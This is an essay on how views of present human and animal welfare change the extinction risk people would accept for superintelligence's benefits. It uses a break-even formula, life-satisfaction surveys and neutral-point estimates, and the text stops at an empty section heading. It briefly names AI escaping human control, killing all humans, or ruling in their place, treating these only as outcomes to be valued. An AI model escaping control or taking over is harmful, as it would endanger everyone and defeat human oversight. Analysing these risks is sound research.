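# How views of present welfare affect the catastrophic AI risk people will accept for large gains

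## The gamble and its break-even risk

Artificial superintelligence is hypothetical AI that would outperform the best human minds at nearly every intellectual task. Its advocates hope that it will cure diseases, end poverty and perhaps greatly extend life. Many researchers, including some who work on the technology, fear that it could escape human control and kill everyone. People disagree about how large a chance of extinction the gains could justify. Part of the disagreement is about how likely disaster is. The rest is about how good life is now, how much better success could make it, and how bad failure would be. A person who rates present life low would seem to have less to lose, and so might accept more risk.

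People expressed both attitudes publicly in the autumn of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reported that in September Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, noted that Hubinger still considered current risks low. Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". A month later Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, gave about a 50% chance that everyone dies. AI development continued, and some people thought it should. The pseudonymous wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argued that never building superintelligence would be worse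 than a moderate existential risk. Earlier in the year the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, had concluded that, for people alive today, even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, called that kind of position abhorrent, and Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, warned that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for a cosmos full of blissful AIs.

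People disagree about the gamble partly because their forecasts differ. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation hosted by Patel (2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) produces systems better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put it above 50%. But people who agree on every forecast can still disagree about whether to take the gamble. Kruger, in *Should we build ASI*, stipulates the odds in a hypothetical global vote on whether to accept a 90% chance of a world without disease in which everyone is rich and can live as long as they want, and a 10% chance that every human dies.

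### Three outcomes and one equation

Decision theorists analyse such a choice by giving each outcome a number, its utility, with better outcomes getting higher numbers. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The standard rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) applied the same kind of averaging to lives. He reasoned that lowering the chance of extinction by 0.1% saves more than eight million lives in expectation, because the world has more than eight billion people.

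Counting lives saved measures only one side of the gamble. Evaluating the full choice requires three utilities: U, the value of a world in which superintelligence arrives and works out well; B, the baseline value if nobody takes the gamble; and D, the value of doom. The blogger Nicholas Decker gives nearly the same list. He writes that for a utilitarian, who judges acts by the total welfare they produce, the answer depends on the extinction risk, the future utility of humanity without advanced AI, and its future utility with it. He leaves out D, which amounts to setting the value of extinction at zero.

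Let p be the probability of doom. The gamble then yields D with probability p and U with probability 1 − p, so its expected utility is

(1 − p)U + pD.

Declining yields B. The two options are equally good when

(1 − p)U + pD = B.

Multiplying out the left side gives U − pU + pD = B. Moving B to the left and the terms in p to the right gives U − B = p(U − D). Dividing by U − D, which is positive as long as success is better than doom, leaves the break-even risk:

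p* = (U − B) / (U − D).

The numerator is the utility that success would add to the baseline, and the denominator is the difference in utility between success and doom. The gamble has the higher expected utility if the actual probability of doom is below p*, and declining has the higher expected utility if it is above p*. Equivalently, the break-even odds of doom against success are (U − B) to (B − D), the ratio of the possible gain to the possible loss.

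Only the relative positions of the three numbers matter. Adding ten to all of them, or doubling them all, leaves p* unchanged, much as the ratio of two temperature differences is the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit. A claim like "life today is worth 1" therefore bears on the gamble only if extinction and success are also given values on the same scale. The usual convention puts extinction at zero, on the reasoning that a world without people contains nothing good or bad for them.

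### Moving each of the numbers

If D = 0 and U = 2, someone who puts the baseline at 1 thinks success would double the value of the world, and breaks even at a risk of (2 − 1)/2, or 50%. The break-even risk is 75% for someone who puts the baseline at 0.5, and 25% for someone who puts it at 1.5. Three people who agree on how good success would be and how bad extinction would be can therefore differ by up to fifty percentage points over the risk they should accept, only because they rate the baseline differently. At Irving's 50%, the first is indifferent, the second accepts the gamble and the third refuses it.

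The break-even risk also depends on D, the value of doom, which can be below zero. Some failures could be worse than extinction, such as a future in which AI systems keep vast numbers of beings alive in misery. Setting D at −1 instead of 0 lowers the break-even risk in the middle case from 50% to 33%, because (2 − 1)/(2 + 1) is one third. Such outcomes need not be likely to have this effect, because D is an average over the ways the gamble can fail. If nine failures in ten mean extinction at 0 and the tenth means a future at −10, D is −1.

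The adjustment can also go the other way. *The standard case for delaying AI* points out that an AI takeover would differ from an asteroid strike because civilisation would go on under AI control and might still build something of value across the galaxies. Anyone who counts the welfare or achievements of AI successors therefore has a reason to set D above zero. At D = 0.5, the break-even risk in the middle case rises to 67%. A person who cares only about humans has no reason to make that change.

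| Baseline (U = 2) | D = −1 | D = 0 | D = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B = 0.5 | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| B = 1 | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| B = 1.5 | 17% | 25% | 33% |

In the top right cell, doom is no worse than the baseline, so there is nothing to lose. If the baseline is lower still, the formula gives a figure above 100%. With D = 0 and B = −0.5, for example, it gives 2.5/2, or 125%. Any risk is then acceptable, because even certain doom would be an improvement. Judging doom an improvement is a much stronger claim than calling the world deeply flawed. In an essay in *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that many moral outlooks should see the present as a moral catastrophe, with most of its potential squandered, but they add that this does not make it worse than extinction. In the formula's terms, they are claiming that B is small compared with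 U. A pessimist who welcomes any risk has to hold that B is below D, and whether any measure of present welfare supports that depends heavily on whose welfare it counts.

Every cell in the table is also above 10%, and the lowest is one in six. On these numbers, even someone who thinks that success would add only a third to the baseline and that doom would be worse than extinction should accept odds like Hubinger's.

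### The baseline is a forecast

B is the value of the path the world follows if nobody takes the gamble, which can differ greatly from how good life is today. Bostrom's paper depends on this difference. It opens by comparing building superintelligence to risky surgery rather than to Russian roulette. The surgery treats a condition that will otherwise be fatal, which here is ordinary mortality. A patient who loves life may still accept a dangerous operation because they will die soon without it, and by the same logic a contented person can assign B a low value.

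That reasoning takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now. The baseline includes nearly certain death within decades for these people, but not for humanity as a continuing whole. A reply in the discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, apparently by Bostrom himself, explains that the analysis assumes this view and that he would not endorse it all things considered. The paper therefore shows what follows from one choice of B and leaves open whether that choice is right.

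wolajacy lowers the baseline by a different route, with a prediction about investment. Progress in AI currently depends on an enormous and nervous flow of money, the post argues, so a pause would probably turn into a long AI winter, and the opportunity might not return. The slogan is "if no one builds it, everyone dies". If that forecast is wrong, and a pause only postpones superintelligence while the technology becomes safer, then declining today includes the chance of a better gamble later. B goes up, perhaps close to U, and the break-even risk for going ahead now drops accordingly.

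Other dangers also raise the break-even risk, because they lower the baseline, which is the expected value of a world without superintelligence. Suppose such a world would be worth 1 if it survived, but has a 20% chance of destroying itself by some other means. Its expected value is then 0.8, and with U = 2 and D = 0 the break-even risk rises from 50% to 60%. (This assumes U already accounts for any dangers that remain after success.) The estimate of present welfare is unchanged in this example, so a low baseline can come from pessimism about the future as well as from a low estimate of present welfare.

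### When the baseline hardly matters

The formula also limits how much a low view of the present can explain. With D = 0, the chance of success needed to make the gamble worth taking is 1 − p* = B/U, so halving the baseline B halves the required chance. This effect is large when the prize is modest. If U starts at twice B, the required chance falls from 50% to 25%. But if U starts at a hundred times B, it falls from 1% to 0.5%, so the break-even risk rises only from 99% to 99.5%.

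| Value of success (D = 0) | Break-even risk at B = 1 | Break-even risk at B = 0.5 | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| U = 1.1 | 9% | 55% | 45 |
| U = 2 | 50% | 75% | 25 |
| U = 10 | 90% | 95% | 5 |
| U = 100 | 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 |
| U = 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.95% | 0.05 |

In the fourth row, halving the baseline changes the decision only for someone who puts the probability of doom between 99% and 99.5%. Hubinger's and Irving's estimates are both far below that range. Someone who believes success would be a hundred times as good as the baseline should accept the risk at either estimate, whether present life is pleasant or dreary. The baseline matters most when the upside is a modest multiple of it.

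Some people do put the upside that high. *Mourning a life without AI* says that AI will more likely than not kill every human within 20 years. Its author still expects a better life on average than in a world without recent AI progress, because there is some chance of a utopia in which people live for billions of years. If the value of a life grows in proportion to its length, a billion years is worth 20 million times as much as the fifty a young adult might otherwise expect, so it makes no practical difference whether those fifty years are happy. The essay mourns the ordinary family life its author had hoped for, which suggests that the author does value life in the present.

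The size of U depends partly on what counts as success. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any time, all wonderfully happy and free, with no war and very little suffering. They argue that the gap between the present and this utopia may be very small compared with the gap between the utopia and the best future humanity could feasibly reach. Suppose, purely for illustration, that today's world continued is worth 1, the common-sense utopia 3 and the best feasible future 1,000. Two people with the same opinion of present life could then have different break-even risks, 67% if gambling for the common-sense utopia and 99.9% if gambling for the best feasible future. Halving the value of today's world raises the first figure to 83%, but the second only to 99.95%.

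The curvature of utility, by contrast, lowers the break-even risk, because diminishing returns can keep U close to B even when wealth multiplies. In the economist Charles Jones's models, whether a one-in-three chance of extinction is worth taking depends on this curvature.

### What a refusal implies

The formula also gives how large B must be, relative to U, to justify declining a given risk. With D = 0, declining a 10% risk requires B to be more than 90% of U, so success would have to improve on the baseline by less than about 11%. Declining a 1% risk requires the improvement to be about 1% or less. It is hard to believe that a future like the one in Kruger's vote, without disease and with great wealth for all, would be so small an improvement.

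Someone who refuses the gamble can still value success highly if they set D well below zero. With B = 1 and U = 2, a break-even risk of 10% requires D = −8, and a break-even risk of 1% requires D = −98. Extinction would then be eight or ninety-eight times as far below zero as the baseline is above it. Someone could defend such figures by pointing to the fear and pain of the event, or to a serious chance of fates worse than death. But people who call extinction the loss of everything don't usually mean something this bad, because D = 0 already represents the loss of everything good.

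Someone who refuses the gamble can instead reject the expected-utility method. *How reasonable is taking extinction risk* holds that no benefit is worth any risk of everyone dying, and compares taking such risks to playing Russian roulette a hundred times for a million dollars a round. The chance of surviving all hundred rounds is about one in 83 million. The comparison works best against a society that would keep accepting new extinction risks indefinitely. It has less force against a single gamble, particularly if success might make later gambles unnecessary. The example also doesn't support a total refusal, which implies that no probability of doom, however tiny, could be outweighed. No finite values of U, B and D produce that result when success is better than the baseline. Total refusal conflicts with one of the axioms of expected utility theory, though those axioms also raise a problem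 for people who accept the gamble.

### The circularity problem

The standard account of where these utilities come from is in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). It shows when numbers can represent a person's preferences between gambles. Four conditions are enough. The person can compare any two options (completeness). If they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C (transitivity). Given those preferences, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to them as B (continuity, the axiom that a total refusal violates). Mixing two options with the same chance of some third outcome does not reverse their order (independence). If a person meets these conditions, utilities can be assigned to outcomes so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Their preferences determine those utilities except for the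 choice of a zero and a unit.

Moorhouse and MacAskill define the value of futures in this way, though they apply the axioms to which prospects are impartially better rather than to what any individual prefers. They put extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. To value some other future, they find the gamble between those two extremes that is exactly as good as having that future for certain. If the gamble needs a 30% chance of the best future, the value is 0.3. On this definition, calling a eutopia (their word for a near-best future) more than twice as good as some lesser future means that a coin toss between eutopia and early extinction is better than getting the lesser future for sure. They acknowledge that the results can seem odd. If near-best futures are as rare as they believe, a 60–40 gamble between eutopia and extinction is better than the certainty of many futures that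 look wonderful. They add that a gamble can be the better prospect and still be wrong to choose, for instance because it imposes a great risk on other people.

With D = 0 and U = 1, the break-even risk is 1 − B, and B is by definition the chance of success at which the gamble and the baseline are equally good. The formula therefore only restates the choice used to define B. If a woman would accept at most a 75% risk of extinction for utopia, an observer can infer that she values the baseline at a quarter of success. It would be circular to then say that she accepts the risk because she values the baseline so little, since that low value was inferred from her willingness to gamble.

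The theory still makes predictions, because utilities inferred from some choices constrain others. Suppose a middling future M is better than the baseline B and worse than success U. A man is indifferent between M and an even chance of success or the baseline, and between the baseline and an even chance of M or extinction. With extinction at 0, the first judgment gives M = (U + B)/2 and the second gives B = M/2. Together they imply that B is a third of U, so he should break even at a 67% risk of extinction in a straight gamble for success, even though he was never asked about that gamble. This prediction derives one attitude to risk from two others, without using his opinion of how well life is going.

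A low baseline can explain people's choices only if someone can measure welfare without using gambles. Even then, two people can make the same choices while rating the present differently. Suppose two people both refuse any extinction risk above 29%. The first person's utility equals her welfare, and she rates the baseline at 71% of the welfare of success. The second rates the baseline at only half the welfare of success, but she dislikes risk to welfare itself, and her utility is the square root of welfare. (With welfare at 1 for the baseline and 2 for success, her break-even risk is (1.41 − 1)/1.41, or 29%.) An observer could not tell from this gamble alone which of them thinks much better of the present.

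Economists and philosophers have argued since the 1950s over whether such a separate quantity exists. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if individuals and an impartial observer all satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, and the observer is indifferent whenever every individual is, then the observer's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. Harsanyi read the utilities as amounts of welfare, and so took the theorem as support for utilitarianism. Amartya Sen objected that the theorem does not justify this reading. The utilities represent preferences between gambles, and a person's welfare might be the square of their utility, or any other increasing function of it, in which case adding up utilities is not adding up welfare. John Weymark made the objection precise in 1991. The conditions allow an observer's preferences to be represented by expected utility,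 but other numerical representations order the gambles in the same way, and the conditions do not determine which of them, if any, measures welfare.

John Broome's *Weighing Goods*, also from 1991, partially defends Harsanyi's reading. Broome asks what makes one outcome better for a person by a given *amount*. Everyday talk about amounts of good is vague, and he tentatively suggests that it gets much of its meaning from how people weigh goods against each other, including how they weigh a gain in one possible outcome against a loss in another. If so, utility is a reasonable measure of good, because there is no more exact notion for it to misrepresent. Moorhouse and MacAskill's definition is similar in spirit. Under it, they can still argue about values by asking whether a future with a thousand times as many happy people should rank far above a smaller one, and letting the answer shape which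 gambles seem worth taking.

On Broome's view, calling the present a quarter as good as success and calling a 75% risk of extinction break-even express the same judgment, and the useful questions are about the facts that support it, such as how long people live, how many there are and how much they suffer. On Sen's view, there are two judgments, one about welfare and one about risk, and the link between them can be tested. People who rate life poorly on a scale that involves no gambles should then accept higher risks than people who rate it well, provided that both groups agree about success and doom and have the same attitude to risk.

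## How good is life now, and for whom?

The best-known measure of welfare that involves no gambles comes from the Gallup World Poll. Respondents place their own life on an imagined ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026), the rankings chapter of this year's World Happiness Report, ranks 147 countries by their average answers from 2023 to 2025. Finland comes first at 7.76. The United States scores 6.82, China 6.07 and India 4.54. Afghanistan is last at 1.45, nearly two points below Sierra Leone, the next lowest. A simple average of the national scores is about 5.65. It gives Iceland as much weight as India, but 5.6 is adequate as a round figure for the world.

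### What the official figures measure

Ladder scores reflect people's judgements of their lives as a whole, which can differ from how they feel day to day. Respondents to the same poll also report whether they experienced various emotions during much of the previous day. Positive ones (laughter, enjoyment, learning something interesting) are about twice as common as negative ones (worry, sadness, anger). Helliwell and colleagues find that national income and healthy life expectancy predict ladder scores but not positive emotions. These are only correlations between national averages. Still, someone who thinks welfare consists in feeling good has less reason to expect much from an AI-driven boom in wealth and health than someone who measures welfare by people's overall judgements of their lives.

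Poverty figures measure material conditions. According to the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026), 811 million people, or one in ten, live on less than $3.00 a day, and 3.7 billion live on less than $8.30. These amounts are adjusted for price differences between countries. The counts show how many people lack basic goods, but they leave out friendship, safety and freedom, and cannot show whether a poor person's life is worth living. Costa Ricans are much poorer than Americans on average, yet Costa Rica ranks fourth on the ladder and the United States 23rd.

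The third standard measure is life expectancy, the average age newborns would reach if today's death rates never changed. It does not measure how good those years are. The United Nations put global life expectancy at 73.3 years in 2024, up from 70.9 during the COVID-19 pandemic. More recent UN-based figures in INED's *All countries*, a table from France's national demographic institute, give 73.8 years for the world, 64.4 for Africa and 80.1 for Northern America. The table also gives 7.7 deaths a year per thousand people, or about 64 million a year in a population of 8.3 billion. Many arguments for launching AI quickly are based on this death toll.

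### The neutral point

The break-even formula compares life with extinction, so it needs one more number from the ladder. This is the neutral point, the level at which being alive is neither better nor worse for a person than not being alive. It marks the place of doom on the scale. If the average score is S, the neutral point is N, and success would bring everyone to 10, then

p* = (10 − S) / (10 − N).

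With S at 5.6, success adds 4.4 points. If the neutral point is 0, doom and success are ten points apart and the break-even risk is 44%. If the neutral point is 2, they are eight points apart and the break-even risk is 55%. If it is 5, they are five points apart and the break-even risk is 88%.

| | Ladder score | N = 0 | N = 2 | N = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 5.6 | 44% | 55% | 88% |
| Finland | 7.76 | 22% | 28% | 45% |
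| Afghanistan | 1.45 | 86% | 107% | 171% |

On these assumptions even the average Finn should accept Hubinger's 10%. At Irving's 50% the Finn should refuse wherever the neutral point lies, and the average Afghan should accept. For the average person in the world, the neutral point decides the matter: refuse if it is 0, accept if it is 2 or 5. (Finns and Afghans would face a single shared gamble, so they could not each act on their own figure.)

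The figures above 100% imply that the average Afghan would be better off dead. That is hard to believe of a whole country, and it is at least as likely that 2 is the wrong neutral point for people there. In one survey, respondents in Ghana and Kenya put the neutral point at 0.56. With that value, Afghanistan's break-even risk falls to 91%.

### Where people put it

The plausible range for the neutral point runs from 0 to 5, and both ends have troubling implications. If it is 0, even a life of constant agony can't be bad for the person living it, because the scale has no lower score. If it is 5, the middle of the scale, the average life is worse than nothing in 46 of the 147 countries, including India, Pakistan and Nigeria, and saving a typical life there would do harm. Small shifts within this range also matter a good deal outside the AI debate. *Current estimates of the neutral point and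 some conceptual notes* (Dupret and Plant, 2026) gives the example of someone who would live another 30 years at 7 out of 10. Saving that person is worth 60 points of wellbeing if the neutral point is 5, and 150 if it is 2.

Dupret and Plant, who work on wellbeing measurement at the Happier Lives Institute, collected the eight available survey estimates. The last column below converts each into a break-even risk for the average person in the world.

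| What the survey asked about | Neutral point | Sample | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The level that is worse than dying | 0.56 | 70, Ghana and Kenya | 47% |
| The level at which life is no longer worth living | 1.26 | 79, UK | 50% |
| Trading length of life against quality | 2.00 | 75, UK | 55% |
| Policies that save people from dying | 2.39 | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | 58% |
| The level at which they would rather be alive than dead | 2.49 | 35, probably UK | 59% |
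| Policies that save people from non-existence | 2.54 | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | 59% |
| The balance between satisfied and dissatisfied | 5.30 | 128, UK | 94% |
| The minimum acceptable level for an extra year of life | 6.05 | 101, probably UK | above 100% |

The average of the eight estimates is 2.82, which gives a break-even risk of 61%. But the estimates differ mostly because the questions were worded differently, and averaging hides that. Two of them come from one British pilot study, reported in *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?* (Samuelsson, Dupret and colleagues, 2023). On average, respondents put the point where a person goes from dissatisfied to satisfied at 5.3, but the point where they would be indifferent between life and death at only 1.3. Apparently many people would choose to go on living a life that dissatisfied them.

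The relevant answer depends on what welfare is. Dupret and Plant point out that a hedonist, who thinks welfare is happiness, has a principled reason to put the neutral point of a happiness scale in the middle, where people are neither happy nor unhappy. If welfare is instead a person's own judgement of their life, it may be up to each person to say where life stops being worth continuing. The two views might agree about particular lives, since someone who scores 2 for satisfaction could be about neutral for happiness.

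For the AI gamble, the questions that mention death or non-existence seem the most relevant, because doom would bring one or the other. The answers to these questions all lie between 0.56 and 2.54, which puts the break-even risk between 47% and 59%. That range is fairly narrow given how much the questions differ, but most of the samples are tiny and several of the surveys are unpublished. Most of the surveys also used scales other than the ladder, and nobody has shown that a 2 for life satisfaction is the same as a 2 on a ladder of possible lives.

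### If the scale is not a ruler

The calculation assumes that each step on the ladder adds the same amount of welfare. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025), an Oxford working paper, explains that nobody knows the shape of the relationship between the scores people report and their welfare. The step from 8 to 9 might be a much bigger improvement than the step from 3 to 4. If the neutral point is 0 and welfare grows with the square of the score, the average life has only 31% of the welfare of a life at 10, and the break-even risk rises from 44% to 69%. If welfare instead grows with the square root of the score, the average life has 75% of the welfare of a life at 10, and the break-even risk falls to 25%.

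Some evidence points against such strong curvature. In a pilot study, Samuelsson and colleagues tested for it with several kinds of question and found tentative signs that people use the scale in roughly equal steps. They also cite a 2008 study by the economist Andrew Oswald, in which people's ratings of their own height rose roughly in a straight line with their measured height. But the pilot had only 128 participants, and height is much easier to judge than welfare.

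Comparing countries also requires assuming that a 6 means the same thing to everyone. French respondents report lower satisfaction than their circumstances would suggest, and women report higher satisfaction than men despite doing worse on many objective measures. These patterns might reflect real differences in welfare or different uses of the scale. Barrington-Leigh (2024) found that people with little education tend to use only the lowest, middle and highest numbers, which distorts averages, presumably more so in countries where schooling is scarce. Researchers can partly correct for differences in scale use by asking everyone to rate the same fictional people. According to Samuelsson and colleagues, the remaining biases are usually too small to turn a positive effect into a negative one. That is reassuring when judging whether a policy helps, but a moderate bias still matters for a break-even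 risk, which depends on the sizes of the gaps in welfare.

The ceiling at 10 is the least secure assumption. Respondents judge their lives against the best life they think possible for them, and few probably have centuries of perfect health in mind. If success would be worth 100 on the same scale, the break-even risk is 94% with a neutral point of 0 and more than 99% with a neutral point of 5, so the neutral point hardly matters. But success might also fall well short of 10. If it only raised average satisfaction to Finland's level, the break-even risks at neutral points of 0, 2 and 5 would be 28%, 38% and 78%. Greater wealth does not guarantee even that much. Since 2006–2010, ladder scores have fallen significantly in fifteen Western industrial countries and risen significantly in only four, although most of these countries grew richer.

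### Counting animals

All these figures leave out non-human animals, and many more animals than humans live under human control. Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses UN Food and Agriculture Organization data, reports that 87.9 billion land animals were slaughtered for food in 2024, most of them chickens. The total rose by 1.85% in a year, more than twice as fast as the human population. The number of animals alive at one time is more useful for comparison with the 8.3 billion humans alive now. Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory farmed* estimates that about 23 billion land animals are on factory farms at any moment, along with about 111 billion farmed fish (range 39 to 216 billion).

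Moorhouse and MacAskill think the suffering of farmed animals may offset most or all of the gains in human wellbeing, so the world may be no better overall than it was centuries ago. Kyle Fish reached a bleaker conclusion in the post *Net Global Welfare May Be Negative and Declining*, which weighed rising human welfare against the growing suffering of livestock.

A rough calculation shows why such conclusions are easy to reach. If the neutral point is 2, the average human is 3.6 points above it, and humanity's total is about 30 billion points above it. The 23 billion land animals on factory farms would cancel this out if each were 1.3 points below neutral on the human scale. If the 111 billion fish count as well, each animal would need to be only 0.22 points below neutral. If the neutral point is 5, the human total shrinks to 5 billion points, and the land animals and fish together would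 cancel it out if each were 0.04 points below neutral.

Nobody can measure a chicken's welfare on a human scale, so estimates of total welfare depend heavily on moral weights, the factors used to convert animal welfare into human terms. *Weighing Animal Worth* objects that the people who estimate these weights, and the donors who use them, tend to be sympathetic to animals, and that other researchers might arrive at much lower numbers. In Kyle Fish's model, global welfare would be roughly flat if the weights were a third as large, and positive and increasing if they were lower still. Fish accepts that the result is sensitive to the weights, especially those of chickens, fish and shrimp, but says that total welfare would be negative even if shrimp counted for nothing.

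Some people dispute even the claim that farmed chickens have bad lives. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2023) cites one description of chickens raised for meat as having the most wretched lives of all farm animals. He also cites the agricultural economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk, who concluded that the birds' lives are short and dull but worth living, noting that they have plenty of food and water and that only about 5% die before slaughter. Mogensen adds that even if Norwood and Lusk are wrong, the huge number of chickens need not be decisive. On some views, goods such as friendship, art and understanding have priority over simple pleasures and pains, so the best human lives could outweigh any number of animal lives that are only slightly bad.

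Suppose the suffering of farmed animals does make total welfare today negative. Whether any gamble is then worth taking depends on what would happen to the animals in each outcome. Let human welfare be worth 1 today and 2 after success, and let the suffering of farmed animals be worth −1.2 today, so the baseline is −0.2. If doom ends both human life and farming, it is worth 0. If success replaces factory farms with something kinder, it is worth 2, the break-even risk is 110%, and any risk is acceptable. But a richer civilisation might farm more. If success doubles the suffering, it is worth 2 − 2.4 = −0.4, which is worse than both the present and extinction. The gamble then beats the baseline only if the probability of doom is *above* 50%, so someone who accepts it on these grounds is hoping for human extinction, with superintelligence as the means.

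*Forecasting farmed animal numbers in 2033* projects that farms will slaughter 11 billion more chickens, 230 billion more shrimp and 4 trillion more insects a year in 2033 than in 2023. Anyone who gives these animals even a little moral weight should expect a world without superintelligence to get worse, unless people change how they treat them.

The value of doom, D, also depends on how well wild animals live. Mogensen cites estimates that the number of land vertebrates fell by an average of 28% over forty years, largely because of humans. If wild animals have lives worth living, human extinction would raise D by letting more of them exist. If most of them live briefly and die painfully, as some biologists and philosophers suspect, the larger populations would lower D. But an AI that kills every human might also disrupt the wild, so these populations might not grow.

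### Pessimists and optimists

Some philosophers think that life is bad for humans too, despite what people say in surveys. David Benatar argues in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) that people exaggerate how well their lives are going. In one international survey that Mogensen cites, 84% of respondents called themselves very or quite happy, and Benatar would attribute much of that to error. This objection is hard to test, because any evidence that people enjoy their lives could reflect the same exaggeration. But it weakens the case for taking a ladder score of 5.6 at face value.

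Benatar's main argument does not depend on how happy people are. Imagine a man whose life has a blissful period worth 5, followed by mild suffering worth −1. If he had never existed, he would have avoided the suffering, which Benatar counts as an advantage. He would also have gone without the bliss, but Benatar does not count that as a disadvantage because nobody would have been there to miss it. On this view, existence has a drawback compared with never existing, and no compensating benefit. Since every life contains some suffering, Benatar concludes that it would have been better for everyone never to have been born.

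Mogensen objects to the last step, which assumes that adding something bad to something neutral always makes the total bad. He imagines the man instead having a life of mild pleasure, worth 1 in each period, without suffering. Benatar accepts that such a life is no worse than never existing. But the life with 5 and −1 surely seems better than the life with 1 and 1. If it is, it cannot be worse than never existing. To avoid this conclusion, Benatar would have to deny that pain at one time can ever be worth bearing for greater happiness at another.

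Even if Benatar is right, his argument gives little reason to take the gamble. It concerns whether to start new lives, and Benatar accepts that a life not worth starting may still be worth continuing. Doom would cut short eight billion lives already under way. Success would create many more lives, and on Benatar's view each would be a harm unless it were entirely free of suffering.

Suffering-focused views give more weight to misery than to happiness. The most extreme, negative utilitarianism, counts only suffering. The philosopher R. N. Smart objected in 1958 that a negative utilitarian should welcome a weapon that could kill everyone instantly and painlessly, and few philosophers now hold the view. Mogensen notes that it does not strictly imply that human extinction would be good, because other animals would go on suffering. Milder versions are more common. In a footnote about unpublished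 work, MacAskill estimates that bad things such as suffering deserve perhaps four to ten times as much weight as good things such as happiness. Weights that large would turn many assessments of the present from positive to negative. In the Gallup data, positive emotions are twice as common as negative ones, so the average day is good on balance if every emotion counts equally, but bad if negative emotions count more than twice as much as positive ones.

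But people who hold such views have a particular reason to fear the gamble, because it could lead to far more suffering. Suppose that suffering makes the present worth −1, and that success would at best abolish suffering, giving a future worth 0. If doom means the painless end of all sentient life, it is also worth 0, and the gamble is worth taking at any risk. But if doom has a one-in-ten chance of instead producing a future with fifty times as much suffering as today, its expected value drops to −5, and the break-even risk drops to 20%.

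Optimists about humanity mostly base their case on the future. At the end of the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit asked whether the good in all of history would outweigh the bad. He leaned towards yes because our descendants "might, I believe, make the future very good". Mogensen observes that "might" is much weaker than "will", and that a pessimist can agree about humanity's potential while expecting people to waste it. If people could make the future very good without superintelligence, or with a safer version built later, Parfit's hope raises both B and U in the gamble. An optimist about humanity can then have a lower break-even risk than a pessimist, even if they agree about how good life is today.

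Some evidence supports this kind of optimism. Around 60% of people lived in extreme poverty in 1950, according to the World Bank's *Extreme poverty*. The World Bank's *Poverty* reports that the number of extremely poor people has fallen from about 2.3 billion in 1990 to 811 million, even though the population grew by about three billion. Between 2006–2010 and 2023–2025, ladder scores rose significantly in 79 countries and fell significantly in 41. Togo, the lowest-scoring country in 2013, has gained almost 1.4 points since then.

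The best reply is that progress has recently slowed. The share of people in extreme poverty is the same as in 2019, and the World Bank expects their number to rise by 2030 unless growth picks up. WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026) describes 25 years of better health, but finds that gains in life expectancy have not fully recovered from the pandemic. Negative emotions have become more common in every region. An optimist can answer that one bad decade undoes little of the past century's progress. Still, the claim that welfare has improved over the long run is much easier to defend for humans alone than when farmed animals are included.

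### Other ways to improve a bad present

Someone who thinks the present is terrible has a strong reason to change it, but superintelligence is only one way to do that. The World Bank estimates that raising poor workers' earnings towards those of comparable workers who are not poor could cut extreme poverty by nearly half, and that bringing employment in poor households up to 75% of working-age adults would cut it by a fifth. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky call the choice between gambling now and never getting the benefits a false dichotomy. For treating disease, they point to gene therapy, cancer vaccines and AI systems built only for medical research. They also suggest preserving people's brains after death until medicine can revive them, though nobody has yet revived anyone this way.

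Remedies like these matter even if they would achieve much less than a successful superintelligence, because they carry little or no risk of extinction. With a neutral point of 2 and success at 10, a gamble with a 50% chance of extinction has the same expected welfare as a certain score of 6. Ordinary progress would only have to raise the world average from 5.6 to just above 6 to beat that gamble, and 21 countries have gained a full point or more since 2006–2010. At a 25% risk, the average would have to exceed 8, which is slightly above Finland's score. At a 10% risk, it would have to exceed 9.2, which no country has come near. Pointing to other remedies is therefore a good reply to people who would accept very high risks because the world is bad, but a much weaker reply to people who expect the risk to be low.

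Possible remedies raise the baseline only to the extent that they are likely to happen, so a cure for poverty that governments could adopt but probably won't adds little. If the average score has an even chance of rising by one point over the coming decades and otherwise stays where it is, the expected baseline is 6.1. With a neutral point of 2, the break-even risk is then 49%, about six percentage points lower than it would be using today's scores alone.

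## What greater wealth is worth: diminishing returns

The ladder calculation defined success as a 10 for everyone but didn't specify what would raise people's scores. Greater wealth is the obvious candidate. Economists have standard ways to value extra consumption (the goods and services people use) and a lower risk of death. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) combines them to calculate how much extinction risk faster growth could justify. His answers range from zero to one in three, depending mainly on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption diminishes.

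### The price of a year of life

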